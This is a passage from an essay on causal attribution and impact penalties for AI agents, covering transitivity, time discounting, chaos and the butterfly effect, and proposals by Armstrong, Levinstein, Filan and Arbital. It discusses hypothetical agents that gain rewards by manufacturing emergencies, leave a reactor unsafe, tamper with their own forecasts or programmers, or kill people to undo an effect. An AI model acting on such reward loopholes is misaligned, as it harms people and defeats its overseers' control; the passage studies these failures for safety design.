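A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to survive, but hardly anyone would say that the boulder caused him to survive. Transitivity, one of Hall's three principles of production, seems to fail here.

Let B be 1 if the boulder falls, K be 1 if the hiker ducks, and V be 1 if he survives:

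K = B

V = ¬B ∨ K

Each link passes the but-for test, since he wouldn't have ducked without the boulder and would have died if he hadn't ducked. But if no boulder falls (B = 0), he survives (V = 1) whatever the value of K. His survival therefore doesn't depend on the boulder, whichever facts are held fixed, so no version of the Halpern–Pearl definition counts the boulder as a cause of it. Multiplying the strengths of the links also gives the wrong result, because each link has strength 1 in these circumstances, which makes the product 1, while the strength from end to end is 0.

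An agent that pushes a vase off a table and then catches it is like the boulder. The push caused the catch, and the catch saved the vase, but the push didn't save the vase. A designer who rewarded rescues and traced them back link by link would also reward the agent for creating emergencies. For example, the maintenance agent could earn rewards by deleting the bookings table every night and restoring it before the clinic opened.

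Lewis nevertheless insisted that causation is transitive, partly because, as *Causes and Explanations* points out, this helped him with preemption. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) says that the NESS test is also transitive, and criticizes one rival version of the test for not being so. But transitivity makes the list of causes very long. *Transitivity and the Ontology of Causation* argues that if causation is transitive, it is very hard to stop everything from causing everything else, because chains that ought to be separate keep passing through the same events.

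Yet people routinely rely on transitivity. When a billiards player hits one ball into another, which knocks a third into the pocket, people conclude that the shot sank the third ball. In *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, Halpern tries to explain when this reasoning is safe, using two cases where it isn't.

In one case, a dog bites Jim's right hand. Jim was going to set off a bomb with his right forefinger, so he uses his left one instead. The bite caused him to press the button with his left hand, and pressing it with his left hand caused the explosion, but the bite didn't cause the explosion. In the other, Billy is in hospital with a disease that won't kill him, but two doses of the medicine for it would. Monday's doctor gives him a dose, so Tuesday's doctor doesn't. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's doctor to hold back, and that kept Billy alive. But Monday's treatment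 didn't keep him alive, since without it he would have had just one dose, on Tuesday.

Halpern's result covers but-for causes. If X₁ is a but-for cause of X₂, and X₂ is a but-for cause of X₃, then X₁ is a but-for cause of X₃ whenever two conditions hold:

- For every value X₂ could take, some value of X₁ would produce it.
- X₂ lies on every causal path from X₁ to X₃.

The dog bite breaks the first condition, because nothing the dog could do would stop Jim from pressing the button. Monday's treatment breaks the second, because the dose affects Billy's body directly as well as through Tuesday's doctor. The boulder also breaks the second, because it threatens the hiker directly. If X₂ has only two values, the first condition holds automatically, and the only remaining requirement is the one that made the strengths multiply. *Probabilistic causality and the question of transitivity* (1983) had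 already proved a sufficient condition for transitivity among causes that merely raise probabilities.

The original clinic story meets neither of Halpern's conditions. Since somebody had mislabelled the backups, nothing the agent could have done would have led the engineer to restore the right one. The deletion also has a second path to the loss, because the bookings are gone if nobody restores anything. The deletion still caused the loss, so the conditions aren't necessary.

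Halpern has another set of conditions that does cover the clinic. Each variable has a default value, roughly the value it takes when nothing happens. The chain holds if the outcome isn't at its default, X₂ stays at its default when X₁ does, and X₃ stays at its default when both X₁ and X₂ do. In the clinic case, the engineer restores nothing if the agent deletes nothing. If neither does anything, the clinic keeps its bookings. The boulder case fails the first condition if survival is the default, because the outcome is then at its default.

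Any alternative values that satisfy the conditions can replace the defaults, and Halpern proves that such values exist whenever X₁ is a but-for cause of X₃. But checking them involves the same calculation as changing X₁ and looking at X₃ directly, so an investigator with a complete model gains little. The conditions are more useful when different people have each examined one link. If the firm finds that the deletion led to the lost bookings, and the clinic finds that the lost bookings led to a missed appointment, they can combine their findings so long as the deletion could not have affected the appointment in any other way and "bookings lost" is a yes-or-no variable.

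### Does causation itself fade?

Michael Moore's claim that causation comes in degrees would give a deeper reason for reducing the agent's share. On this view, an act's causal influence weakens with each further event in the chain and eventually ends, so a court that calls a harm too remote may be stating a fact about causation. Causation would be transitive only over short chains, and Henry VIII's obesity would be a weak cause of the Armada's defeat, or no cause at all.

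The dominoes count against this view. When somebody knocks over the first in a long row, the last falls as surely as the second, and leaving the first alone keeps both upright equally well. If causation weakens with the number of events, the push must be much less of a cause of the last fall than of the second, even though the process is just as reliable. Moore also needs a natural way of counting events, because the degree of causation, if it is a fact about the world, shouldn't depend on how finely somebody describes the process. Time alone doesn't seem to weaken causation either, since a poisoner causes a death just as much whether the victim dies overnight or a year later.

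Moore could reply that in most chains, unlike a row of dominoes, other causes join in at each stage. In the clinic's chain, these include the receptionist who didn't phone the patient and the employer who had nobody to cover for her, so the deletion becomes a smaller part of what produced each successive outcome. This is plausible, but it makes attribution depend on the number of other contributors rather than on distance, which raises the problems of dividing responsibility again. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio went further in 2020 and argued that causal contributions only appear to come in degrees.

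Chain length alone doesn't determine how strongly people think the first event in a chain caused the last. In *Causal networks or causal islands*, Johnson and Ahn tested whether people's causal judgments are transitive. Participants read chains of three events and rated how far the first caused the second, the second caused the third, and the first caused the third. In one chain, Allison exercises, becomes thirsty and drinks a bottle of water. All three ratings were high. In another, Ned eats very spicy food, drinks a lot of water and has to urinate. People rated both links highly but gave a much lower rating to the claim that the spicy food caused him to urinate, even though the two chains are the same length. Johnson and Ahn propose that people remember some chains as a single unit and others as two separate facts.

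In *Interpolating causal mechanisms*, Stephan, Tentori and colleagues (2021) did find an effect of adding a link. In seven experiments, people saw identical data about a cause and an effect, but some learned that the cause acted directly and others that it acted through an intermediate mechanism. Those who knew about the mechanism judged the effect less likely given the cause. Stephan and colleagues think people confuse discovering a mechanism that was there all along with adding a new step to the process. A designer makes the same mistake by applying a factor of 0.9 for every link, however finely the chain is described, so this drop in people's estimates seems a poor model for a penalty.

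*Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information*, however, reports that describing a full mechanism raised people's ratings of causal claims, though by less than it raised their ratings of explanations. The two findings can both be true, because a mechanism might make people more confident that a connection is causal while lowering their estimate of how often the cause produces the effect.

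The kind of link in a causal chain also affects attribution. Nagel and Stephan (2015), in *Mediators or Alternative Explanations*, showed 139 people a table of ten pupils in which one sex got better marks in a sports class. People rated from 0 to 10 how appropriate it was to say that a pupil's sex was crucial for the mark. Some were then told that the difference came from muscles or agility, and others that the teacher liked one sex better. Ratings fell significantly more in the second group, even though both groups understood the statistics equally well.

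In a second experiment, with 201 people, Nagel and Stephan used a funfair ride where a red light sent heavy passengers away, and compared a built-in scale with human operators who had different motives. They found that a deliberate human act displaced the original cause only when it broke a norm. If the same applies to the clinic, people will see the deletion as less important when the engineer ignored the firm's procedure than when he followed it, even though the number of links is the same.

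People also don't seem to give much weight to the length of the causal path when they compare two agents. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, 98 of 136 participants drew the story as a chain from the first agent through the second to the outcome, and 32 of those added a direct arrow from the first agent to the outcome. The diagrams people drew had no detectable effect on how much they thought each agent had caused the outcome. But all these studies used very short chains, so they can't show whether people would attribute less to an agent ten or twenty links away.

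### Discounting by time

Agents that learn from rewards usually value a reward less the later it comes. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value, where γ is slightly below 1. This keeps the total reward finite when the task has no fixed end, and it encourages the agent to finish its task sooner. But an impact penalty is part of the reward, so it also shrinks with delay unless the designer makes an exception.

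With γ at 0.99, a harm 500 steps away counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, of its full weight. Losing the bookings, a harm of 1,000 points, then subtracts less than 7 points from the agent's score. Suppose the maintenance agent can free storage worth 20 points in two ways. It can delete the bookings table tonight, or it can wipe only the backups, in which case the clinic loses everything when the disk fails 500 steps later. The first plan loses far more points than it gains, while the second gains about 13 points overall even though the clinic suffers the same loss.

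The result also depends on how long each time step is. If a step lasts a minute, 500 steps take a little over eight hours. If the designer switches to half-minute steps and keeps the same γ, the same delay takes 1,000 steps and the harm counts for about 0.004 per cent of its full value. To keep the original result, the designer has to raise γ to about 0.995, much as the factor for each link had to rise when the chain had more links.

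Distant harms are harder to forecast, and people have time to step in, as they would during the 48 hours that Railway allows before a deletion becomes permanent. These are sensible reasons to give distant harms less weight, but they should be counted in the probabilities. If there is an even chance that somebody will notice the missing backups in time, the expected harm is half as large, and discounting it again only favours slow damage over fast damage. In chaotic systems, a small difference can also grow with time. Park's *Causation Beyond Manipulation* explains this with the butterfly effect.

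A designer can avoid the problem by discounting only the task reward and penalizing the agent for the full expected harm at the time it acts. The penalty then has to be based on predictions of future harm, which creates difficulties for the step-by-step baseline.

### Harms that arrive after the comparison

As with the clinic's bookings, a step-by-step baseline can miss a delayed harm completely, even without any discount. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, which drops it on the floor several steps later. By then the baseline includes the vase on the belt, so the vase breaks in both the baseline and the actual outcome, and the agent is not penalized for the breakage.

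The designer could penalize the agent for putting vases on belts, but the penalty would have to depend on where each belt goes, because in a vase factory the belt may lead to the next stage of production. Someone would have to supply this kind of causal knowledge for every task.

The more general solution is to simulate both worlds forward with the agent idle, so that the agent is penalized for the breakage as soon as it puts the vase down, however long the belt is.

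This solution backfires when the agent is halfway through a dangerous job. Suppose it is building a nuclear power plant that is nearly ready to run but has no safety features yet. If the agent stops now, the plant will start up and release radiation, and the simulated future used as the baseline includes that leak. Adding the safety features prevents the leak, so a penalty on every large departure from the baseline applies when the agent makes the plant safe. This gives the agent a reason to leave the plant dangerous, whereas in the case of the open front door it merely had no reason to close the door.

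If the agent had installed the safety features before the reactor could run, stopping would never have led to a leak, and the penalty would never have discouraged it from finishing. Both orders of work end with the same plant, so an impact penalty shouldn't treat them so differently.

Turner's method removes part of the problem by counting only added harms that also occur under the agent's full plan. An agent that judges its whole plan in advance is penalized for the leak only if the plan leaves out the safety features, so it has a reason to include them. But if an agent discovers the danger after the penalties for its earlier steps have been assessed, the method does not reward it for preventing the leak, because the leak is already in both of its simulated worlds.

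The simulation must also stop after a finite number of steps. If it covers 500 steps, a harm at step 501 is not counted against the agent. The agent therefore gains by delaying harm, as it does under a discount, but here the cutoff sets exactly how long the delay must be.

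## What chaos does to each attribution rule

As time passes, the difference an act makes to the state of a chaotic system grows, whereas discounting assumes that the act matters less. Suppose that on the night the maintenance agent deletes the bookings table, the extra disk activity makes the server's fan blow out slightly warmer air. A year later, a storm floods another clinic in another country. If the weather is chaotic, the storm might well not have happened without that extra heat. Whether the flood counts as an effect of the deletion then depends almost entirely on the attribution rule.

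### The doubling map

The doubling map is about the simplest chaotic system there is. Its state is a number x, which is at least 0 and less than 1. At each step x doubles, and if the result is 1 or more, one subtracts 1:

x → 2x modulo 1

So 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Nothing about this is random, but a small difference between two starting values also doubles at every step. A nudge of 2⁻⁴⁰, which is less than a trillionth, grows to 1/2 after 39 steps. That is as far apart as two states can get, if we treat 0 and 1 as neighbours, like the two ends of the hour on a clock face. (The fortieth step turns a nudge of exactly 2⁻⁴⁰ into 1, which the map discards, so the two states coincide again. With almost any other nudge of about that size, they never do.)

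The doubling also destroys information. Say that an outcome happens when x is below 0.1, and that all we know is that x started somewhere below 1/8. The chance of the outcome is 0.8 at the start, 0.4 after one step, 0.2 after two and 0.1 after three, where it stays. Someone who knew nothing about the start would also put it at 0.1. Mathematicians call this property mixing, because it resembles a drop of ink spreading through a glass of water:

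lim P(Bₜ | A₀) = P(B) as t → ∞

A₀ is any event that covers a range of states at time 0, and Bₜ is an event at time t. The formula doesn't apply to a single exact state, because that state determines the whole future, so the probability of Bₜ is either 0 or 1.

Now let the outcome be the storm, with probability 0.1, and let the deletion be a nudge of size δ. As before, D is 1 if the agent deletes the table:

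storm = 1 if 2ᵗ(x + Dδ) modulo 1 is below 0.1; otherwise storm = 0

If every starting value x is equally likely, the chance of a storm is 0.1 whether D is 0 or 1. But the nudge changes which starting values lead to a storm. After enough steps, unless we know δ extremely precisely, what happens with the deletion tells us nothing about what would have happened without it. The two worlds are like separate rolls of a ten-sided die:

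| | Storm without the deletion | No storm without the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Storm with the deletion | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| No storm with the deletion | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The deletion is as likely to prevent a storm as to bring one about. Once the storm has happened, however, only the first row is still possible, and the chance that the storm would not have happened without the deletion is 0.09/0.10, or 0.9.

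### The butterfly and the sneeze

The philosopher Brett Park found the same combination in the most famous example of chaos, in which a butterfly flaps its wings in Brazil and a tornado strikes Texas a month later. Park keeps the rest of the atmosphere exactly as it was and compares the many precise ways the butterfly could have flapped with the many ways it could have failed to. He finds that three things are true together:

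- **Probabilistic independence.** The tornado is equally likely whether or not the butterfly flaps.
- **Counterfactual sensitivity.** Many slightly different flaps, or failures to flap, would have led to no tornado.
- **Actual counterfactual dependence.** The butterfly flapped and the tornado happened, but without the flap it very probably would not have.

A tornado depends counterfactually on a butterfly's flap only because tornadoes are rare. If the butterfly had flapped differently, the tornado probably wouldn't have happened. Sunshine in the Mojave desert is also sensitive to the flap, since a few alternative flaps would have led to cloud, but the sun would probably have shone anyway. A rule based on actual counterfactual dependence would therefore attribute disasters to the butterfly, but not sunny days.

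Park contrasts the butterfly with John, who sneezes in London just before the tornado touches down. The tornado is also equally likely with or without the sneeze, but this is because no version of the sneeze could have made any difference. Equal probabilities can therefore mean either that an act has no influence or that its influence is too finely detailed to show up as a correlation.

Park illustrates the second possibility with the baker's map, which stretches a square to twice its width, cuts it in half and stacks the halves, like dough. The starting points that end up in the top half of the square form vertical stripes. After two steps there are two wide stripes, and starting inside either one guarantees ending in the top half. After eleven steps there are 1,024 stripes, each 1/2,048 of the square's width, and starting somewhere in any region of reasonable size gives about a one-half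 chance of ending in the top half.

Park concludes that there is no correct answer to whether the butterfly caused the tornado, because the meaning of "cause" is indeterminate here. It could mean dependence of any kind, or only dependence that is regular enough to predict and use. People never had to choose between these meanings, because the dependence they discover in ordinary life is nearly always the usable kind. Park compares this to Daniel Dennett's example of an imaginary tribe that uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marsh, which is methane. When a tribesman comes across acetylene, which also explodes, his past use of the word doesn't settle whether acetylene is glug.

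Looking for a causal chain between the flap and the tornado doesn't settle the question either. Park accepts that one could list a series of weather states, each making the next likely, if the descriptions were fine enough to include the flap's effects. But the chain would not be repeatable, because similar weather on another occasion would develop differently. Tracing the tornado backwards has the same problem. A steep temperature difference explains the tornado, and cloud cover and warm air from the Gulf of Mexico explain the temperature difference. But each step back requires a finer description to make the tornado any more likely, and eventually the description is too fine to be about the weather in the ordinary sense.

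Someone might object that Park compares the wrong events. The butterfly's exact flap made the tornado certain, given the exact state of everything else, whereas the tornado would have been unlikely without a flap. On this view, the flap raised the tornado's probability, and both meanings of "cause" apply. Park answers that this compares an exact event with a broad one, which would make nearly anything a cause. If someone flips a penny and gets heads, that exact flip made heads certain, while flipping a nickel instead would have left the chance at one half, so the choice of coin would be a cause of heads.

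This answer seems right, but it leads to a stronger objection to Park's own view. Suppose somebody picks a red ten-sided die rather than a blue one and rolls a seven. The blue die would have had a 0.9 chance of landing on a different number, so the seven depends on the choice of die much as the tornado depends on the flap. Few people would say that picking the red die caused the seven, and by the same reasoning the flap didn't cause the tornado.

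Weinberger, Williams and Woodward give a more general reason for doubt in *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?*. They argue that causal reasoning works only where the world has certain features, such as large-scale patterns that survive changes in small details. Where enough of these features are missing, causal analysis may not apply to a system at all, and a law linking X to Y isn't enough to make X a cause of Y. On this view, calling the flap a cause misuses the concept. Park draws on their work and thinks it is compatible with indeterminacy.

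### What each rule attributes

An attribution rule has to return some verdict, whatever the word "cause" means. These are the verdicts on the deletion and the storm a year later, assuming that the puff of warm air really does nudge a chaotic atmosphere:

| Rule | Did the deletion cause the storm? | How many acts from a year earlier count? |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | very probably | nearly all |
| Halpern–Pearl | very probably | nearly all |
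| NESS | yes if one describes events exactly, no if broadly | nearly all, or none |
| Probability-raising | no | almost none |
| Production | doubtful | nearly all, or almost none |
| Proximate cause | no | almost none |
| Discounting | a reduced share of whatever another rule attributes | the same acts as under the other rule |

**But-for.** If the only alternative to deleting the table was to leave it alone, the deletion has a 0.9 chance of passing the test. But the test requires only that some alternative would have prevented the storm, and the agent could also have deleted the table a second earlier or later. Under each alternative the storm has an independent 0.1 chance of occurring, so the chance that at least one of the three would have avoided it is 1 − 0.1³, or 0.999. With fifty alternatives, even a sunny day with a probability of 0.9 would almost certainly depend on the act, since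 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.995. The same is true of every time someone boiled a kettle that night, and each of these acts has a degree of responsibility of 1.

Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, every but-for cause is a cause, so it attributes at least as many effects to the agent as the but-for test does. It also allows parts of the intervening weather to be held at their actual values, which can add cases where changing the agent's action prevents the storm. Ranking worlds by normality doesn't reduce the attribution, because a night when the agent leaves the table alone is normal.

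**NESS.** A set of conditions that is sufficient for the storm a year before it happens has to include almost every detail of the atmosphere. The deletion is a necessary element of that set, because without it the set no longer guarantees the storm. But the set is sufficient only if it includes the deletion's exact timing and heat. If we describe the deletion only as happening at about eleven, no set is sufficient and nothing qualifies as a cause. Wright would probably reject the exact version, since he requires causal laws and no such law connects deleted tables with storms.

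**Probability-raising.** The probability is 0.1 with or without the deletion, so the deletion's causal strength is zero by Sprenger's measure. A penalty based on expected harm would also be zero. This seems the right answer for a designer, because leaving the table alone would not have made anyone safer from storms.

However, an impact penalty that compares one simulated future that includes the act with one that doesn't behaves more like the but-for test. After a few weeks, the weather in the two futures differs as much as the weather in two futures picked at random. Writing a harmless log entry would therefore get about the same penalty for its effect on the weather as starting a wildfire, and the penalty would not help in choosing between them.

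**Production.** An unbroken physical process may lead from the fan to the storm, which would satisfy Hall's principle of locality. Intrinsicness is harder to satisfy, because what the warm air leads to depends on everything else around it. Park cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculation for two oxygen atoms bouncing around a closed container. The gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe noticeably changes where the atoms meet by their 56th collision. If influences this slight can count as production, nearly every earlier event that could have affected the storm helped to produce it, but hardly any did if production requires a process that would work similarly in other surroundings.

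**Proximate cause.** A flood victim might be able to satisfy the but-for test in court, because civil claimants usually have to show only that something is more likely than not, and 0.9 is well above one half. But the same proof would work against anyone who boiled a kettle, so only the limits on remoteness can exclude these claims. A storm isn't a foreseeable kind of damage from a deleted table, and it isn't one of the risks that made the deletion careless.

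**Discounting.** A discount shrinks the agent's penalty but removes none of the absurd attributions. Suppose a designer applies a factor of 0.99 a day to the but-for test, and the flood counts as 1,000 points of harm. After a year, about 2.6 per cent of the penalty remains, so the agent loses about 26 points, as does every other agent that did anything that night.

The discount also gets the physics wrong. With a factor of 0.99 a step, a difference in the doubling map counts for about 68 per cent of its original weight after 39 steps, when it is more than 500 billion times larger. The act does become less useful for predicting the outcome. In the example where x started below 1/8, knowing this raised the chance of the outcome by 0.7 at first, then by 0.3, then by 0.1, and after the third step by nothing, whereas a weight discounted by a fixed factor never reaches zero.

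The right speed also varies between systems. Park puts the timescale of chaos at about 14 days for the weather and about five seconds for a double pendulum. A database is hardly chaotic, and a table that the agent deleted without a backup is still missing ten years later.

### How well real weather fits

Park assumes that the weather is at least approximately chaotic in this mathematical sense. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that a simplified model of moving air with three equations is chaotic. In that model, as in the doubling map, one can forecast as far ahead as one likes by measuring the starting state precisely enough.

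The physicist Tim Palmer argues that Lorenz's butterfly illustrated something more extreme. According to Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, Lorenz's 1972 talk about the butterfly drew on a 1969 paper about flows with many sizes of eddy. Errors in the position and strength of large weather systems double about every three days, errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside clouds double faster still. Each improvement in detail therefore buys less extra time than the last. If a forecast is good for seven days and each halving of the grid adds half as much time as the previous one, the limit is

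7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days

Reducing the initial error cannot extend the forecast past that limit, unless the error is reduced to exactly zero. If this is right, making an act smaller hardly delays its effect on the weather. But nobody has proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, the full equations of fluid motion, behave this way.

Mixing needs some adjustment too, because the sun heats the atmosphere and the seasons change. The chance of a storm settles at whatever is usual for the time of year rather than at one fixed value. Some broad events, such as greenhouse gas emissions, change what is usual, so their effect on the chance of a storm doesn't disappear in two weeks.

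Scientists also disagree about whether something as small as a butterfly can matter. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), responding to Palmer in *Butterfly effects*, argue that a butterfly in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between molecules dominates at such small scales. They say this is a separate question from whether the equations are sensitive to their starting values. Palmer replied that their model is plausible but heuristic, and that no rigorous proof or disproof exists. *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon* (Campbell, 2025) describes the dispute a year later, when Pielke's answer was still "a categorical NO" and Shen called the butterfly a metaphor.

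If Pielke and colleagues are right, the warm air from the server's fan is like John's sneeze, and the deletion fails the but-for test for the storm through that route. But the deletion also led an engineer to work on the problem, and if he drove to the office early, his car stirred up much more air than a butterfly does. Their argument may therefore rule out only the smallest acts as but-for causes, which would leave the test open to the problem of chaos for larger ones.

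Palmer's side of the dispute has some support from a simplified computer model of turbulence. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues, 2024) reports that the random jostling of molecules was enough to make even the largest motions in the model unpredictable. With values typical of the air near the ground, the paper's formula implies that motions a kilometre across become unpredictable after about 17 minutes. This time hardly depends on how strong the noise is. Real fluids may not behave this way, and the full equations are too demanding to simulate under such conditions to check. If real fluids do behave this way, any storm depends on countless molecular accidents as well as on anything an agent did.

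The two-week limit is also in some doubt. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, to make its forecasts match the weather of 2020 as closely as possible. Errors at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. But nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions in advance, and when Vonich and Hakim used the adjusted conditions in Pangu-Weather, another AI model, errors fell by at most 21 per cent.

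Some of this success may also reflect how AI models work rather than how the atmosphere works. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that AI weather models are chaotic but usually lack the very fast growth of tiny errors that Palmer describes. They trace this to training data that leaves out small and fast motions. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a similar weakness in four models that forecast probabilities.

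Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that tiny errors grow slowly in the version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time, and its forecasts are useful for 9.3 days. In the version that moves forward an hour at a time, tiny errors grow much faster, and the forecasts are useful for only 2 days. An auditor who used Pangu-Weather to work out what would have happened without a small disturbance could therefore conclude from the 24-hour version that the disturbance didn't cause a storm several days later, and from the one-hour version that it did.

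## Proposed rules for unpredictable long-run effects

If almost every act changes the weather, a penalty that covers the weather will be about the same for a careful plan as for a reckless one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI risk, made a more general version of this objection to penalties that count the variables an agent affects. According to Arbital's *Low impact*, even twitching a thumb sends out gravitational ripples that will eventually exert a tiny force on atoms across the galaxy. Every act therefore affects almost every variable, so the penalty is at its maximum whatever the agent does and doesn't influence its choices.

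Measuring how far things move doesn't solve the problem. The penalty might be proportional to

E‖o(π) − o(π₀)‖

which is the expected distance between the outcome of the agent's plan π and the outcome of doing nothing, π₀. In a chaotic atmosphere, that distance is about the same for any act, so the agent might as well make the air end up somewhere useful.

Filan turned this worry into two test cases about an agent that has to cool a data centre. In one, the agent can cool the building normally or start an ice age, which cools it more efficiently and disturbs the air molecules just as much. In the other, normal cooling happens to send some hurricanes to uninhabited land, but the agent can instead send the same number to industrial countries, which destroys their capacity to emit greenhouse gases and makes the data centre easier to cool. In both cases, the agent should cool the building normally.

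Suppose the impact R is 0 for doing nothing and 1 for anything else, and normal cooling earns slightly less than the ice age:

| Plan | Reward for the task | Total after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Cool normally | 8 | 8 − μ |
| Start an ice age | 10 | 10 − μ |

If μ is below 10, the agent starts the ice age, and if μ is above 10, it does nothing. No value of μ makes it cool the building normally.

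Testing might not reveal the fault. An agent with a simple model of its surroundings will treat most of the world as unaffected by its actions, so the penalty will seem to work. If the agent later learns that its actions affect everything, the penalty will stop constraining it. Arbital warns that by then the agent may be too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

### Coarser variables

One remedy is to ignore the molecules and measure averages, such as the mean temperature of each region. Normal cooling hardly changes these averages, but an ice age changes them by several degrees, so this rule handles the first case well.

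The hurricane case is harder. If the penalty measures the worldwide number of hurricanes, it does not apply to a plan that sends them to industrial countries, because the total stays the same. If it measures the number in each country, it applies to that plan but also to normal cooling, which moves hurricanes from place to place by accident. The designer could count only hurricanes that do serious damage, but that rule would begin a list of everything people care about, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

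### Comparing forecasts

Armstrong and Levinstein also use coarse variables, but compare forecasts instead of individual futures. They propose describing the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If X means that the AI came on and V lists the values of all these quantities, the R in their formula u − μR can be

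R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where the maximum is over every possible list of values.

This approach forecasts the outcome with and without the act and then takes the difference, whereas Arbital's distance compares the individual futures first and then averages the differences. In the doubling-map example, a storm had a 0.1 chance of happening with or without the agent's act, but it happened in only one of the two futures 18 per cent of the time. A penalty on the expected difference between futures is therefore 0.18 for any act, while the difference between the forecasts is 0.1 − 0.1, or zero. If the agent deliberately steers a storm, the forecast with the act rises to 1 and the difference is 0.9. In principle, this approach gives the right answer in both of Filan's cases.

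The maximum is a poor way to combine the differences, though. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no variables that behave like separate coin tosses. Each possible list of values then has probability 1/2¹⁰⁰. If the agent takes control of k of the variables, R is

(2ᵏ − 1)/2¹⁰⁰

This is nearly 1 if the agent controls all hundred variables, but less than a trillionth if it controls half. Steering a few hurricanes would barely change the result unless μ were extremely large. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula could also work. Adding up the differences over all the lists and halving the total gives 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is 1/2 when the agent controls one variable. But the result is then almost the same whether the agent controls ten variables or all hundred.

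Choosing μ is also risky. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a value so large that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI does something useful, but they warn that the AI might go from doing nothing to doing something dangerous in one step.

### Cancelling the ripples

An agent might also reduce its penalty by forcing the world back towards the baseline. Arbital suggests that it could build a weather-control system so that its later acts no longer disturb the weather, or edit its programmers to behave as they would have if it had done nothing. It might also spread across galaxies to hold everything else in place.

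Comparing forecasts removes much of this incentive, at least for the weather. If nobody can predict how an action will affect the weather, the action doesn't change the forecast, so the agent has nothing to cancel. Controlling the weather would increase the penalty, because a storm with a 0.1 chance of happening would become certain or impossible.

The same reply doesn't work for predictable effects. If an agent cures cancer, the forecast death rate falls, and in an example on Arbital the agent kills people to restore it. Armstrong and Levinstein's partial answer is to compare only worlds in which the task succeeded. In their example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, something else picks a stock at random. People announce afterwards whether the chosen stock beat all the others. The penalty then compares a world where the AI's advice succeeded with one where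 the random pick did. The investors get rich in both, so the AI has no reason to make them poor again. A cure discovered by luck would likewise lower the death rate. However, the method needs a reasonable chance of success without the AI, which an ambitious task may not have.

### Noise to one agent, a choice to another

A rule based on forecasts depends on who is forecasting. In Armstrong and Levinstein's version of the election breakfast example discussed earlier, the voter is unpredictable, so the forecast for the election is about the same whether the AI cook serves apricots or biscuits, and the cook can serve either without penalty. In Filan's version, the cook knows that biscuits will change the result. Serving them then changes the forecast completely, and Filan says that impact penalties typically lead the cook to make apricots.

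Filan also describes a variation by Armstrong in which only the AI can cook a "mega-breakfast", better than any other, and serving it would change the election result. Filan leans towards serving the ordinary breakfast in this case, and thinks this supports choosing apricots in the original. But the two cases seem different when judged by foresight alone, because a cook that doesn't know how breakfast affects votes isn't exercising political power, however good its food is.

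Armstrong and Levinstein regard poor foresight as helpful because it brings the two forecasts closer together and so separates accidental effects from deliberate ones. This seems reasonable for judging an agent. Suppose two agents start a data centre's pumps at exactly three o'clock, and a storm later hits a city. One agent had no idea this would happen, while the other knew that waiting a second would have spared the city. The physical effects are the same, but only the second agent chose for the storm to hit the city.

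As a penalty, however, the rule fails for a very good forecaster. If an agent could foresee every storm, it would give each one a probability of 0 or 1. Normal cooling would change which storms happened, so the rule would heavily penalize both normal cooling and the plan to attack industrial countries, and Yudkowsky's original objection would apply again.

Arbital objects that counting only foreseeable effects might permit an agent to release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Whether it would depends on which variables the rule includes. If a poison will kill a thousand people somewhere in a world of eight billion, each person's risk of death rises by only about one in eight million, but the forecast number of deaths rises by a thousand. A rule that includes total deaths would therefore count the harm.

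Worse forecasts could lower the agent's penalty, just as a crude world model could. Armstrong and Levinstein consider an AI that changes the part of itself that estimates probabilities. They reply that an AI committed to low impact would preserve that commitment, but admit that this isn't fully reassuring.

A designer could instead try to prevent the agent from choosing among its long-run effects. Suppose the pumps can start at any of a hundred moments that cool the building equally well, and ten of those moments lead to a storm. If a separate device picks the moment at random, the chance of a storm stays at 0.1, even if the agent knows which moments lead to one. The device doesn't have to predict the weather. This wouldn't stop an agent that can keep adjusting its actions afterward, though, and controlling the weather probably requires repeated adjustments.

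### Could an agent really steer a storm?

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that chaos limits what even an arbitrarily intelligent forecaster can predict. It compares the problem to pinball, where nobody can predict the ball's path beyond a few bounces, and puts the limit for weather at about ten days. On this view, no agent could arrange a hurricane a year ahead by choosing when to switch on a fan. But it adds that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, if they adjust their actions daily.

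Computers can already search for disturbances that would move a storm in a weather model within a few days. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north to Canada in September 2022. They looked for small changes to the atmosphere that would turn it into something like Hurricane Sandy, which veered west into the American coast in 2012.

They used gradient descent. The computer runs the forecast, works out how changing each part of the starting conditions would affect the result, adjusts those conditions slightly in the best direction, and repeats. Here it did so 1,000 times. The score rewarded low pressure near where Sandy came ashore, since low pressure means a strong storm, and penalized large changes to the starting conditions.

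Within 48 simulated hours, the altered Fiona turned sharply west and reached the target. Four other hurricanes gave similar results over two to four days:

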